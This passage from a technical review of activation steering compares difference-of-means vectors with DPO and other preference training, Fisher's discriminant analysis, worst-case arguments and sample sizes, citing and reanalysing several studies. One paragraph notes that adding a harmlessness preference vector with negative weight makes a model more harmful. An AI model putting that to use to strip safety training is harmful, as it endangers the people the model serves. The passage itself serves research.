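Jafari and colleagues come closest to comparing δ with the effect of training. They used DPO to train one set of small weight changes on pairs covering thousands of styles and topics. For 150 of these concepts in six models, they compared the resulting average shift in activations with the concept's difference-of-means direction. The cosine between the two was higher for changes that affect the whole response, such as its language or format, than for ones like argument framing, where what the model should do depends on what it has already written. A low cosine shows only that the difference of means fits poorly, and some other fixed direction might still fit.

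### One vector against full training

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested how much of preference training δ reproduces on a broad preference dataset. They computed δ from 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using the last token of each response at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and added it at every token. They also tried a version based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations down into many learned directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. They averaged the differences in feature activations and converted the result back into a single vector.

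Their measure was the loss of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w - \ell_l) - \gamma\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 5$. The unsteered model had a loss of 6.99. The steered models had these losses on the validation pairs:

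| Strength of the vector | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, activations | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.66 | 5.64 |
| Difference of means, SAE features | 5.64 | 5.58 | 5.46 | 5.39 | 6.14 |

Training all the model's weights brought the loss down to 2.19. A small adapter reached 2.58, although it too acted only at layer 12. The adapter strengthens or weakens different SAE features depending on the current activation, so its effect changes from token to token. The best plain vector therefore achieved 28% of the loss reduction from full training, the best SAE vector 33% and the adapter 92%.

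Even 28% is probably too high. The loss at the weakest setting of the plain vector was already 1.30 below that of the unsteered model, but making the vector twenty times stronger lowered it by only another 0.05. A vector with so little effect is very unlikely to have caused the first drop. Extending either row back to a strength of zero gives a loss of about 5.7, so I suspect that the unsteered loss came from a slightly different set-up. If 5.7 is the right starting point, the plain vector achieved about 2% of the improvement and the SAE vector about 9%. A run at strength zero would show which starting point is right. Either way, a model that gave both responses in every pair the same average log-probability would have a loss of $-\log\sigma(-5) \approx 5.01$, which is better than any of the steered models.

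δ could have been tested better. Averaging over a response's tokens often works better than reading only the last one, and a linear classifier at the same layer could tell chosen from rejected responses with only 54.75% accuracy. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good assistant. Full training cut the model's score on GSM8K from 53% to 4%, and the adapter cut it to 7%. In a test of open-ended responses, the adapter's answers won 1.0% of comparisons, while the original model's won 8.5%. Ferrao and colleagues do not report such scores for the plain vectors, which may have done less damage.

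A fixed vector can do better if one trains it. Bidirectional Preference Optimization (BiPO), which *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes, freezes the model and uses a DPO-style loss to learn a single vector $v$. Starting from $v = 0$, the first step goes in the direction

$$-\nabla_v \mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_v \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_v \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

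This is also a difference of two averages, but it averages gradients, whereas δ averages activations. The gradients measure which change would make a response more likely, while the activations record what the model represents as it reads the response. A property that differs strongly between the two sides but has almost no influence on what the model writes would add a lot to δ and almost nothing to the trained vector.

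*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares BiPO with DPO on two tasks. In ConFiQA, the model must answer from a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training, and the score is how often the right answer appears. In TL;DR, the model summarises Reddit posts, and the score is how often a judge prefers its summary to a human-written one.

| Task and model | Before (%) | One trained vector (%) | DPO (%) | Vector's share of DPO's gain |
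|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 82.0 | 88.9 | 76% |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2 7B | 39.3 | 84.9 | 79.3 | 114% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J 6B | 44.4 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 42% |
| TL;DR, LION Llama 3 8B | 71.4 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 50% |

The vector reproduced most or all of DPO's effect on the narrow task and about half of it on summaries. Small controllers that adjust their output to the current activation did better on summaries, reaching 61.7% with GPT-J and up to 82.8% with LION. Zhang and colleagues used DPO models released by others and did not match the training data or computing time, so the shares are rough.

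### Which layers carry the effect

A single direction would be easier to use if preference training acted at one depth, but studies place its effect at different depths. Raina and colleagues found the clearest one-directional pattern late in the model, around layers 22 to 30 of 32. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) places the effect in the middle layers.

Chaudhury ran Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base model then favoured the chosen response. The middle layers had the largest effects. A regression that sets weak coefficients to zero left a non-zero coefficient only for layer 8 of the 16. Four principal components of the tuned model's activations at layer 9 reproduced nearly the full effect.

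This comparison is weak evidence about DPO because it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the tuned model's other training. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so a larger change in activations there went with a smaller gain. The four components summarise the tuned model's activations, not the difference between the two models, so they don't show that training added only a few directions.

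The small effect of late layers is also puzzling. If Chaudhury replaced the base model's whole residual stream with the tuned model's, doing so at the last layer should make the base model answer almost exactly like the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model favours the chosen responses hardly more than the base model does. The large effects in the middle layers would then come partly from joining the first half of one model to the second half of another.

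The two results need not conflict, because a change that starts in the middle layers stays in the residual stream and can also show up in late layers. Steering has mostly worked best in the middle layers. Of the four layers that Ferrao and colleagues tried for their adapter, layer 12 of 26 gave the lowest loss, and the BiPO work on Llama 3.1 70B used layer 31 of 80. But training may make changes in many places. Zhang and colleagues switched off each of Llama 3 8B's 32 attention layers in turn, before and after DPO, and measured how much each one pushed the model towards the right answer on ConFiQA. The average effect changed sign in 8 layers, and after DPO 11 layers still pushed the model away from the right answer on average.

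### Preference vectors in weight space

One can also subtract whole models. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained one copy of a model with DPO on the original labels and another with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped. If $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the weights of the two copies, the preference vector is

$$\phi = \theta_+ - \theta_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta\,\phi.$$

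They made one such vector for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and added both to the starting model. Varying η between −1 and 1 raised or lowered each quality fairly smoothly. A negative η for harmlessness makes the model more harmful, so this method is dual-use in the same way as δ.

The weight changes from training on the original and swapped labels were only partly opposite, with cosines from −0.47 to −0.71, so the copy trained on swapped labels is not redundant. If both changes have the same length, they share a component that makes up between 15% and 27% of the squared length of each, a fraction given by $(1 + \cos)/2$. The model learns this component whichever response is labelled as better. It might include the format of the texts, for example. Subtracting one change from the other removes it, much as δ removes what the prompt contributes to both responses.

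The full vector gave better results than the change from the original labels alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helpfulness score rose from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. But Liang and colleagues compared both at η = 1, and with these cosines the full vector is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long, again assuming equal lengths. Some of the gain may come from the larger step.

With DPO, the vectors were almost identical across three random seeds (cosines of 0.999). With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used with a separate reward model, the weight change from either set of labels was fairly stable across seeds (cosines of 0.87 to 0.93), but the difference between the two changes varied much more (cosines of 0.21 to 0.26). This suggests that PPO changed the weights in mostly the same way for both sets of labels, so subtracting one change from the other left mainly noise.

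A preference vector is a single direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Like any fine-tuning, it can change activations differently for every prompt, so the success of these vectors doesn't mean one direction in activation space would be enough. They also take much more compute to make than δ. Making the two vectors required training four models, which took about four hours on eight H100 processors for Llama 3.1 8B.

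### When one direction should be enough

Suppose that a dataset teaches $k$ behaviours in equal shares, and that each has its own direction $u_j$ of length 1, at right angles to the others. Then

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j, \qquad \cos(\delta, u_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With one behaviour, δ matches that behaviour's direction exactly. With four, its cosine with each behaviour's direction is 0.5, and with 25 it is 0.2. Steering with δ also pushes the model towards all the behaviours on every prompt, even when only one is wanted.

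A single direction, δ, is worse at reproducing behaviours that conflict. If half the pairs reward short answers to simple questions and the other half reward long answers to difficult ones, the differences in length cancel, and δ may contain almost nothing about length. DPO can still learn the rule because the weights it changes can affect simple and difficult questions differently.

A single direction should therefore reproduce much of the effect of preference training when the behaviour is narrow and the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way throughout the dataset. Concise reasoning in mathematics seems to be such a case, since its direction transferred from one set of problems to another. The reported gains from PALRS also came from data limited to one kind of task. UltraFeedback mixes many kinds of request and several standards of quality, so δ should reproduce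 little of the effect of training on that dataset, although δ may still help predict what DPO will teach.

A developer can check this before steering by splitting the pairs by topic or type of request, computing δ for each group and comparing the results. Comparing single pairs is less informative because their differences are so noisy that they can look unrelated even when the underlying behaviour is consistent. If the groups' vectors are similar, a single vector has a good chance of adding or removing the behaviour. If they differ, subtracting the overall δ would remove at most what the groups share, and the model would keep much of what it learned about which behaviour to use when.

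## What a difference of means captures, according to discriminant analysis

Adding δ can change what a model writes even when δ poorly distinguishes individual chosen responses from rejected ones. This can happen because, according to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the direction that best separates two groups is usually not δ, the direction from one group's average to the other's. For steering, moving from one average towards the other often matters more than separating the groups.

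### Fisher's criterion

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced discriminant analysis in 1936 to tell species of iris apart. He used the length and width of the sepals and petals of 50 flowers from each of three species, as Mardia (2023) describes in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that makes the gap between two species' averages as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within a species. The spread matters because a gap of one centimetre separates two species well if flowers of the same species differ by a millimetre or two, but badly if they differ by several centimetres.

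The same question applies to chosen and rejected activations. Assume that chosen and rejected activations have the same covariance matrix Σ, called the within-class covariance. If each activation $h$ gets the score $w^\top h$, its dot product with a direction $w$, then the average scores of the two sides differ by $w^\top\delta$, and the scores on each side have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Fisher's criterion is the squared gap divided by this variance:

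$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w}{w^\top \delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is a single number, and we can set it to 1 because the length of $w$ does not affect $J$. The solution is therefore $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, or any nonzero multiple of it, and the maximum of $J$ is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot among responses of the same class.

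The two directions $w$ and δ are parallel if $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = c\,\delta$ for some number $c$. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives $\Sigma\delta = \delta/c$, so they are parallel exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, a vector that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives this condition for measurements rescaled to have equal variances. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) states that the two directions coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, meaning that activations vary equally in every direction. This is stricter than necessary, because isotropy makes the directions coincide for every possible δ, while a particular δ only has to be an eigenvector.

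### An example with two axes

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = (2, 1).$$

Chosen responses have an average activation of $(1, 0.5)$ and rejected ones $(-1, -0.5)$, so the difference of means is $\delta = (2, 1)$. Within each group, the standard deviation is 2 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second. Activations might vary so much on the first axis because they also depend there on the topic of the question. Fisher's direction, which here divides each component of $\delta$ by the within-group variance on that axis, is $w = (2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$, about 56° away from $\delta$.

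| Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within a group | Separation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis, (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 31% |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 16% |
| δ = (2, 1) | 5 | 4.03 | 1.24 | 27% |
| w = (0.5, 4) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 13% |

The separation is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which equals the square root of $J$. Along δ, it is the population version of the discriminability index $d'$ that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. The error rates apply to a classifier that splits the two groups halfway between their averages. If both groups are equally common and normally distributed, the error rate is $\Phi(-\text{separation}/2)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under these assumptions, as Fan and colleagues note, Fisher's direction gives the lowest error rate of any classifier, linear or not. Fisher's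 criterion doesn't require normality.

As a classifier, δ does worse here than the second axis alone. The averages differ more on the first axis, so δ gives it twice the weight of the second, even though the first axis is much noisier.

The cost of using δ can be large in high dimensions too. Fan and colleagues consider a case in which half of the axes have ten times the variance of the other half, and the mean difference is spread evenly over all of them. The maximum of $J$ is then about three times its value along δ. If a classifier that uses δ is wrong 31% of the time, one that uses Fisher's direction should be wrong about 19% of the time. (They give 6.7%, but they multiply the separation by 3 instead of by $\sqrt{3}$.)

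All these error rates are for single responses. Identifying the chosen response in a pair that shares a prompt is easier, as Galatolo and Beloucif found with their probes. For that task, Σ should be replaced with the covariance of the difference between the two activations, in which the prompt's contribution cancels. Suppose that prompts account for 3.75 of the variance of 4 on the first axis and none of the variance on the second. Each response then has a remaining variance of 0.25 on each axis, so the difference has a variance of 0.5 on each axis. This covariance is isotropic, so δ is the best direction for ranking the pair, and it would pick the wrong response in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. Real data won't be this simple, and the advantage will usually be smaller.

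### Filters and patterns

The distinction between $w$ and δ had already caused problems in brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain does something. They distinguished a *filter*, the weights that best extract a signal from the measurements, from a *pattern*, the way the signal shows up in them. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good filter, while a surgeon who wants to avoid cutting tissue involved in a particular function needs the pattern.

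In the simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus a heartbeat and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second reading from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. Both sensors get equally large weights, although the second records none of the signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because only the first reading changes when the signal does.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. They write the measurements as the pattern $a$ times the filter's output, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with that output. Only one pattern makes this possible, and it is proportional to the covariance of the measurements times the filter:

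$$a \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance over both groups together, which equals $\Sigma$ plus a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$. For Fisher's filter, $\Sigma w = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta$. Since $\delta\delta^\top w$ also points along $\delta$, $\Sigma_x w$ has the same direction as $\Sigma w$. The difference of means is therefore the LDA filter's pattern. In the two-axis example, $\Sigma w = (4 \times 0.5,\ 0.25 \times 4) = (2, 1)$, which is $\delta$.

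A direction that classifies poorly can therefore still be the right one to add. Adding δ to the average rejected activation moves it from $(-1, -0.5)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, which is the average chosen activation. Moving it along $w$ instead, until Fisher's classifier gives it the same score as the average chosen activation, takes a step of about $(0.15, 1.23)$ and ends at $(-0.85, 0.73)$. That step covers less than a tenth of the distance to the chosen average on the first axis and goes too far on the second. If later layers respond mainly to the first axis, the step will have little effect on what the model writes.

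Fel and colleagues tested the two kinds of direction on an image classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. They added a penalty for relying on a "background" direction, which they computed from 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. The difference of means worked better for this purpose than the trained probes they tried. When they tested a series of directions running from the filter to the pattern, results improved steadily towards the pattern.

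The theory assumes that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to compute the direction. Pasting the same bird onto two backgrounds nearly ensures this, but a preference pair usually doesn't, because the chosen response may differ from the rejected one in several ways.

The distinction between filters and patterns also applies to sparse autoencoders. Fel and colleagues explain that the encoder, which computes how active a feature is, works as a filter, while the decoder, which writes the feature back into the activation, works as a pattern. They recommend using the encoder's direction to detect a concept and the decoder's to specify what a model should not rely on.

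### When the two directions nearly agree

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, state a lemma that δ aligns strongly with Fisher's direction whenever $\Sigma + \gamma I$ has a bounded condition number. This matrix is the covariance with a constant γ added to every variance, an adjustment researchers often make when they have too few examples to estimate Σ well. Its condition number is the ratio of its largest variance in any direction to its smallest.

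How strong the alignment is depends on the bound. For a condition number κ, a standard inequality gives

$$\cos(\delta, w) \ge \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa}.$$

The angle is thus at most 19° for κ = 2, 37° for κ = 4 and 79° for κ = 100. In the two-axis example, κ is 16, so the angle could be up to 62°, and the actual 56° is close to that limit. A condition number well above 100 would not be unusual in a space with thousands of dimensions, so in practice the lemma guarantees close agreement only if γ is large.

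Increasing γ turns Fisher's direction towards δ. With γ = 1, the example gives $w = (2/5,\ 1/1.25) = (0.4, 0.8)$, which is 37° from δ and has an error rate of 19%. As γ goes to infinity, the direction of $w$ approaches that of δ. The difference of means is therefore the direction LDA gives when it ignores the covariance.

There is a good case for keeping the covariance when the only goal is detection. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes LDA as often more discriminative. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses LDA to tell harmful prompts from safe ones because prompts with the same label vary widely in length, wording and style. It reports that a direction adjusted for this variation generalised better to other prompts than the plain difference of means.

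Other results favour δ when the texts differ from the training data. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent true and false statements. They classified activations by their dot product with δ, a method they called *mass-mean probing*. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they first multiplied δ by the inverse covariance, which gives Fisher's direction. Belrose reports on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, that both Marks and Tegmark's work and a later study found reading along δ particularly robust to changes in the data. Belrose also notes that this robustness still lacked a theoretical explanation.

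Part of the explanation may be that $w$ depends on the covariance of the data used to compute it. Suppose the two variances in the example are swapped on a new set of prompts, while the averages stay the same. The old $w$ now puts most of its weight on the noisier axis, so its error rate rises from 13% to 38%, while that of δ falls from 27% to 13%. This is an extreme case, but Haufe and colleagues saw something similar in brain recordings, where filters often differed considerably between datasets from the same person and session while the patterns stayed relatively stable. Which direction transfers better therefore depends on whether the new texts have the same kinds of irrelevant variation as the old ones.

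### A worst-case argument for δ

A pattern, such as the difference of means δ, describes how activations differ between two groups of texts. Steering depends on which directions the model's later layers respond to, and a pattern doesn't contain that information. Belrose proved that δ is, in one sense, the safest choice when those directions are unknown.

Belrose supposes that the model represents the behaviour through a linear readout $\eta(h) = \beta^\top h + \alpha$, where β and α are unknown. Adding a unit vector $u$ changes the readout by $\beta^\top u$. If β were known, the best choice would be to move along it. Belrose otherwise assumes only that the readout predicts the dataset's labels better than a constant guess, and calls such a readout *admissible*. The labels can be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses, as long as the readout remains admissible.

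"Better" here means a lower average loss. The loss must be convex in the prediction, and raising the prediction must never increase the loss on a chosen response or decrease it on a rejected one. The usual losses for training classifiers meet both conditions.

Belrose's first theorem is that every admissible readout satisfies $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. If instead $\beta^\top\delta \le 0$, the average prediction for chosen responses is no higher than for rejected ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing every prediction with its group's average cannot increase the average loss. Replacing both group averages with the overall average then cannot lower the prediction for chosen responses or raise it for rejected ones, so this doesn't increase the loss either. The result is a constant prediction that does at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption that the readout is better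 than any constant.

The second theorem is the converse. If $\beta^\top\delta > 0$, then some positive rescaling of β, with a suitable constant α, predicts the labels better than a constant guess.

Together, the two theorems show that δ is the only direction that increases every admissible readout. For any other direction $u$ of length 1, some admissible readout has the coefficients $\beta = \hat\delta - u$, where $\hat\delta$ is δ scaled to length 1. If θ is the angle between δ and $u$, then $\beta^\top\hat\delta = 1 - \cos\theta$ is positive, but $\beta^\top u = \cos\theta - 1$ is negative, so adding $u$ decreases this readout. It follows, as the third theorem states, that δ maximises the worst-case effect over all admissible readouts.

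In the two-axis example, a readout with $\beta = (1, -1)$ would be wrong about 40% of the time, which is better than chance. Adding $\delta = (2, 1)$ raises this readout by 1, but adding $w = (0.5, 4)$ lowers it by 3.5, even though $w$ separates the groups best. $\beta$ is a poor classifier, but a model trained to predict text need not represent a behaviour in the way that best predicts a particular dataset's labels.

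Adding δ is guaranteed never to have a negative effect, which distinguishes it from other directions, but the effect can be arbitrarily close to zero. Because the loss is convex, an admissible readout stays admissible when it is shrunk towards the best constant guess, and this shrinks the effect of adding δ towards zero. Someone who knows more about β, for example from measuring how changes in activations affect the output, should be able to find a better direction.

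The theorems do not make δ specific to the intended behaviour either, because they hold for every linear readout that predicts the labels. In the egg example from the first section, chosen responses are both less rambling and shorter. If a readout of brevity also predicts the labels, the theorems guarantee that adding δ pushes towards brevity as well.

Two further assumptions limit what the theorems imply for a real model. The theorems use the true averages of the two groups, but a dataset provides only estimates. They also concern a linear readout at one layer, and later layers are not linear. A large enough step along δ may move the activations to values that never occurred in training, where a readout that held for ordinary text no longer describes what the model does.

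Some differences between groups also do not appear in δ, such as the conflicting length preferences in the previous section. The same can happen when labellers always prefer a moderate length, if the rejected answers are too short as often as too long. Length would then predict the labels almost perfectly, but not linearly. Pham and colleagues try to capture such differences by passing activations through a random non-linear map into a larger space, taking the difference of means there, and mapping the steered activation back.

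They tested this on multiple-choice questions about six behaviours, using Gemma 2 9B. When they subtracted the direction, the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour was 0.14 with their method and 0.23 with the ordinary δ. When they added it, both averages were 0.62. They tried only two strengths each for adding and subtracting, and the same strength may not produce an equally large change in the two spaces, so their method's advantage in subtraction may partly come from making a larger change.

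### Steering tests

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, justify δ in a different way. They ask which fixed vector $v$ brings rejected activations closest to their chosen counterparts, as measured by the average squared distance

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^+ - a^- - v \rVert^2.$$

The fixed vector that, when added to the rejected activations, minimises their average squared distance to the paired chosen activations is δ, the average of $a^+ - a^-$, because an average minimises squared error. This also holds if some coordinates count more than others in the distance. In the two-axis example, adding δ removes the whole squared gap of 5 between the group averages, while adding the best multiple of $w$ removes only 1.5 of it. But moving activations closer to those of chosen responses need not make the model write such responses. As Im and Li note, the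 result also describes an average over all pairs, so some pairs may end up further apart.

They then compared δ with other directions on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. Across the seven behaviours, this probability averaged 71% with δ, 56% with the weights of a trained classifier, and 53% with the main axis of variation among the pair differences. It was also highest with δ for every behaviour.

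Some of that advantage may come from the vectors' lengths. Im and Li gave the classifier's vector a length equal to the standard deviation of activations along it and the main-axis vector a length of 1, and they tried multipliers only up to 3. They acknowledge that the classifier's vector can be much too short. A larger multiplier might have helped both alternatives, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

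*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) avoids this problem by giving Fisher's direction the same length as δ. Each direction's score combined how much steering reduced a behaviour with how coherent the responses remained. Across three models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, Fisher's direction scored higher than δ in only 2 of 21 settings. Individual settings are noisy because each question got a single response, but 2 of 21 is far fewer than expected if the directions were equally good. Pham and colleagues also found that δ generally steered better than LDA in the two models they compared.

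These results have two possible explanations. Pham and colleagues suggest that LDA performs poorly because estimating a covariance reliably takes many more examples than estimating an average, in which case more data would help. Or even a perfect filter may be the wrong thing to add, as in the two-axis example, and more data would not change that.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation because it tests the same directions on both detection and steering. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. For steering, a language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.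 The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but scored less than half as high on steering. If the probe had steered poorly because its filter was badly estimated, it should have been worse at detection too. But the detection task was so easy that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the tie is weaker evidence against bad estimation than it seems.

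The ReFT-r1 result shows how far δ is from the best fixed vector. At test time, Wu and colleagues added the ReFT-r1 direction to the activations in the same way as δ, so the two methods differed only in the vector and its strength. Training the direction with an objective that depends partly on the model's output more than doubled the steering score. This fits with the gap between δ and trained vectors seen on preference data. It doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, which applies to choosing a direction without knowing how the model will respond to it.

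Prompting did better still, with a steering score almost four times that of δ. But the benchmark's training texts may have put δ at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, the Gemma models wrote the ones that did not, and the two sets answered different instructions. δ would therefore include differences in authorship and topic as well as the concept. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, which removes the difference in topic, but they may still have different authors.

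## How many pairs are needed, and what label noise costs

The studies described so far estimated δ using between 50 and 1,000 pairs. The number needed depends on how much the differences within pairs vary around their average, and on how many labels are wrong.

### The error of an estimated direction

Let $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ be the activation difference for pair $i$, with mean δ and covariance $\Sigma_d$. Averaging $n$ independent pairs gives $\hat\delta = \delta + e$, where the error $e$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_d/n$. The expected squared length of $e$ is the sum of its variances over all coordinates, $\text{tr}(\Sigma_d)/n$, so

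$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_d)}{n} = \lVert\delta\rVert^2\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right), \qquad T = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_d)}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

$T$ measures the scatter among pairs relative to the difference they share. If $T = 24$, the squared distance between one pair's difference and δ averages 24 times the squared length of δ.

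The dot product of $\hat\delta$ with δ is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \delta^\top e$. When the error spreads over many directions, very little of it lies along δ and the second term is small. Dividing by the two lengths then gives

$$\cos(\hat\delta, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + T/n}}.$$

With $n = T$ pairs, the cosine is about 0.71. Reaching a cosine of $c$ takes about $T c^2/(1-c^2)$ pairs, which is $4.3\,T$ for 0.9 and $9.3\,T$ for 0.95. The number of dimensions affects this count only through $T$, so a larger model needs more pairs only if its extra dimensions add scatter faster than they lengthen δ.

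Removing a behaviour requires a higher cosine than steering does. At a cosine of 0.9, a step along $\hat\delta$ moves 90% as far in the direction of δ as a step of the same length along δ itself. Anderson and colleagues rotated steering vectors away from their original directions and found that steering mostly still worked at moderate angles, although the results varied a lot between runs. For removal, projecting out $\hat\delta$ at a cosine of c leaves a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the true average difference, which is 44% of its length at a cosine of 0.9 and 14% even at 0.99.

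### Thirty-six behaviours in Llama 2

The most direct measurements of how many pairs are needed come from Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun studied 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. The two sides of each pair differ only in the final answer. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of the same pairs, with 25 draws for each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity between the subset vectors and the reference vector passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these behaviours, and used 250 in the other experiments.

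These cosines are too high as estimates of accuracy, because the reference contains the subset and therefore shares some of its errors. For a random subset of $n$ pairs out of $N$, the expected dot product between the two error vectors is $\text{tr}(\Sigma_d)/N$ instead of zero. The measured cosine is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + T/N}{1 + T/n}}.$$

If the measured cosine is 0.90 with $n = 100$ and $N = 500$, then $T \approx 31$ and the cosine with the true δ is about 0.87. If it is 0.95 at 150 pairs, then $T \approx 24$ and the true cosine is 0.93. The gap between the measured and true cosines is small here, but it grows as the subset approaches the size of the reference set. At $n = N$ the measured cosine is 1 however noisy the data are.

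Comparing two halves of a dataset that share no pairs avoids the problem. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine similarity of $r$, the direction from all the pairs should have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the true direction. For example, $r = 0.6$ gives 0.87.

Braun's data also allow a separate check on $T$. A single pair's difference has an expected squared length of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2(1 + T)$, so the ratio of its length to that of the average vector depends on $T$. The mean ratio was near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. After a correction for the noise in the 500-pair average, these ratios correspond to $T \approx 3$ and $T$ above about 15, which fits the convergence results. The number of pairs needed then varies widely between behaviours:

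| Cosine with the true δ | Pairs if T = 3 | Pairs if T = 15 | Pairs if T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 27 | 43 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 64 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 139 | 222 |
| 0.99 | 148 | 739 | 1,182 |

The smallest entries are rough, because the approximation works best when the error has averaged out over many directions and pairs.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun measured *directional agreement*, the average cosine between a single pair's difference and the average vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer test questions on which steering backfired. The same was true of behaviours with higher $d'$, the separation of the two sides along δ. Directional agreement is roughly the value the cosine formula gives for $n = 1$, so it should be about 0.5 when $T = 3$ and 0.25 when $T = 15$. The formula implies that behaviours with high agreement need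 fewer pairs, which Braun also observed, but it doesn't predict that they respond better to steering.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that steering moved about a third of test questions the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. More pairs would not have fixed most of these failures. They used 250 pairs, enough to bring the vectors close to their limits, with a cosine of about 0.95 even if $T = 24$. The remaining failures probably arise because no single direction suits all the questions.

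Measures such as $d'$ are more useful for comparing datasets or layers than for predicting single cases. Hundia and colleagues found that their shortcut for choosing layers also works in multiple-choice tests. The layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the best possible gain, and the best of the top three layers gave 97%. They then tried to use the position of an input's activation along δ to predict whether steering would work on that input. This worked for multiple-choice datasets with a high $d'$, but the results for free-text answers were inconsistent.

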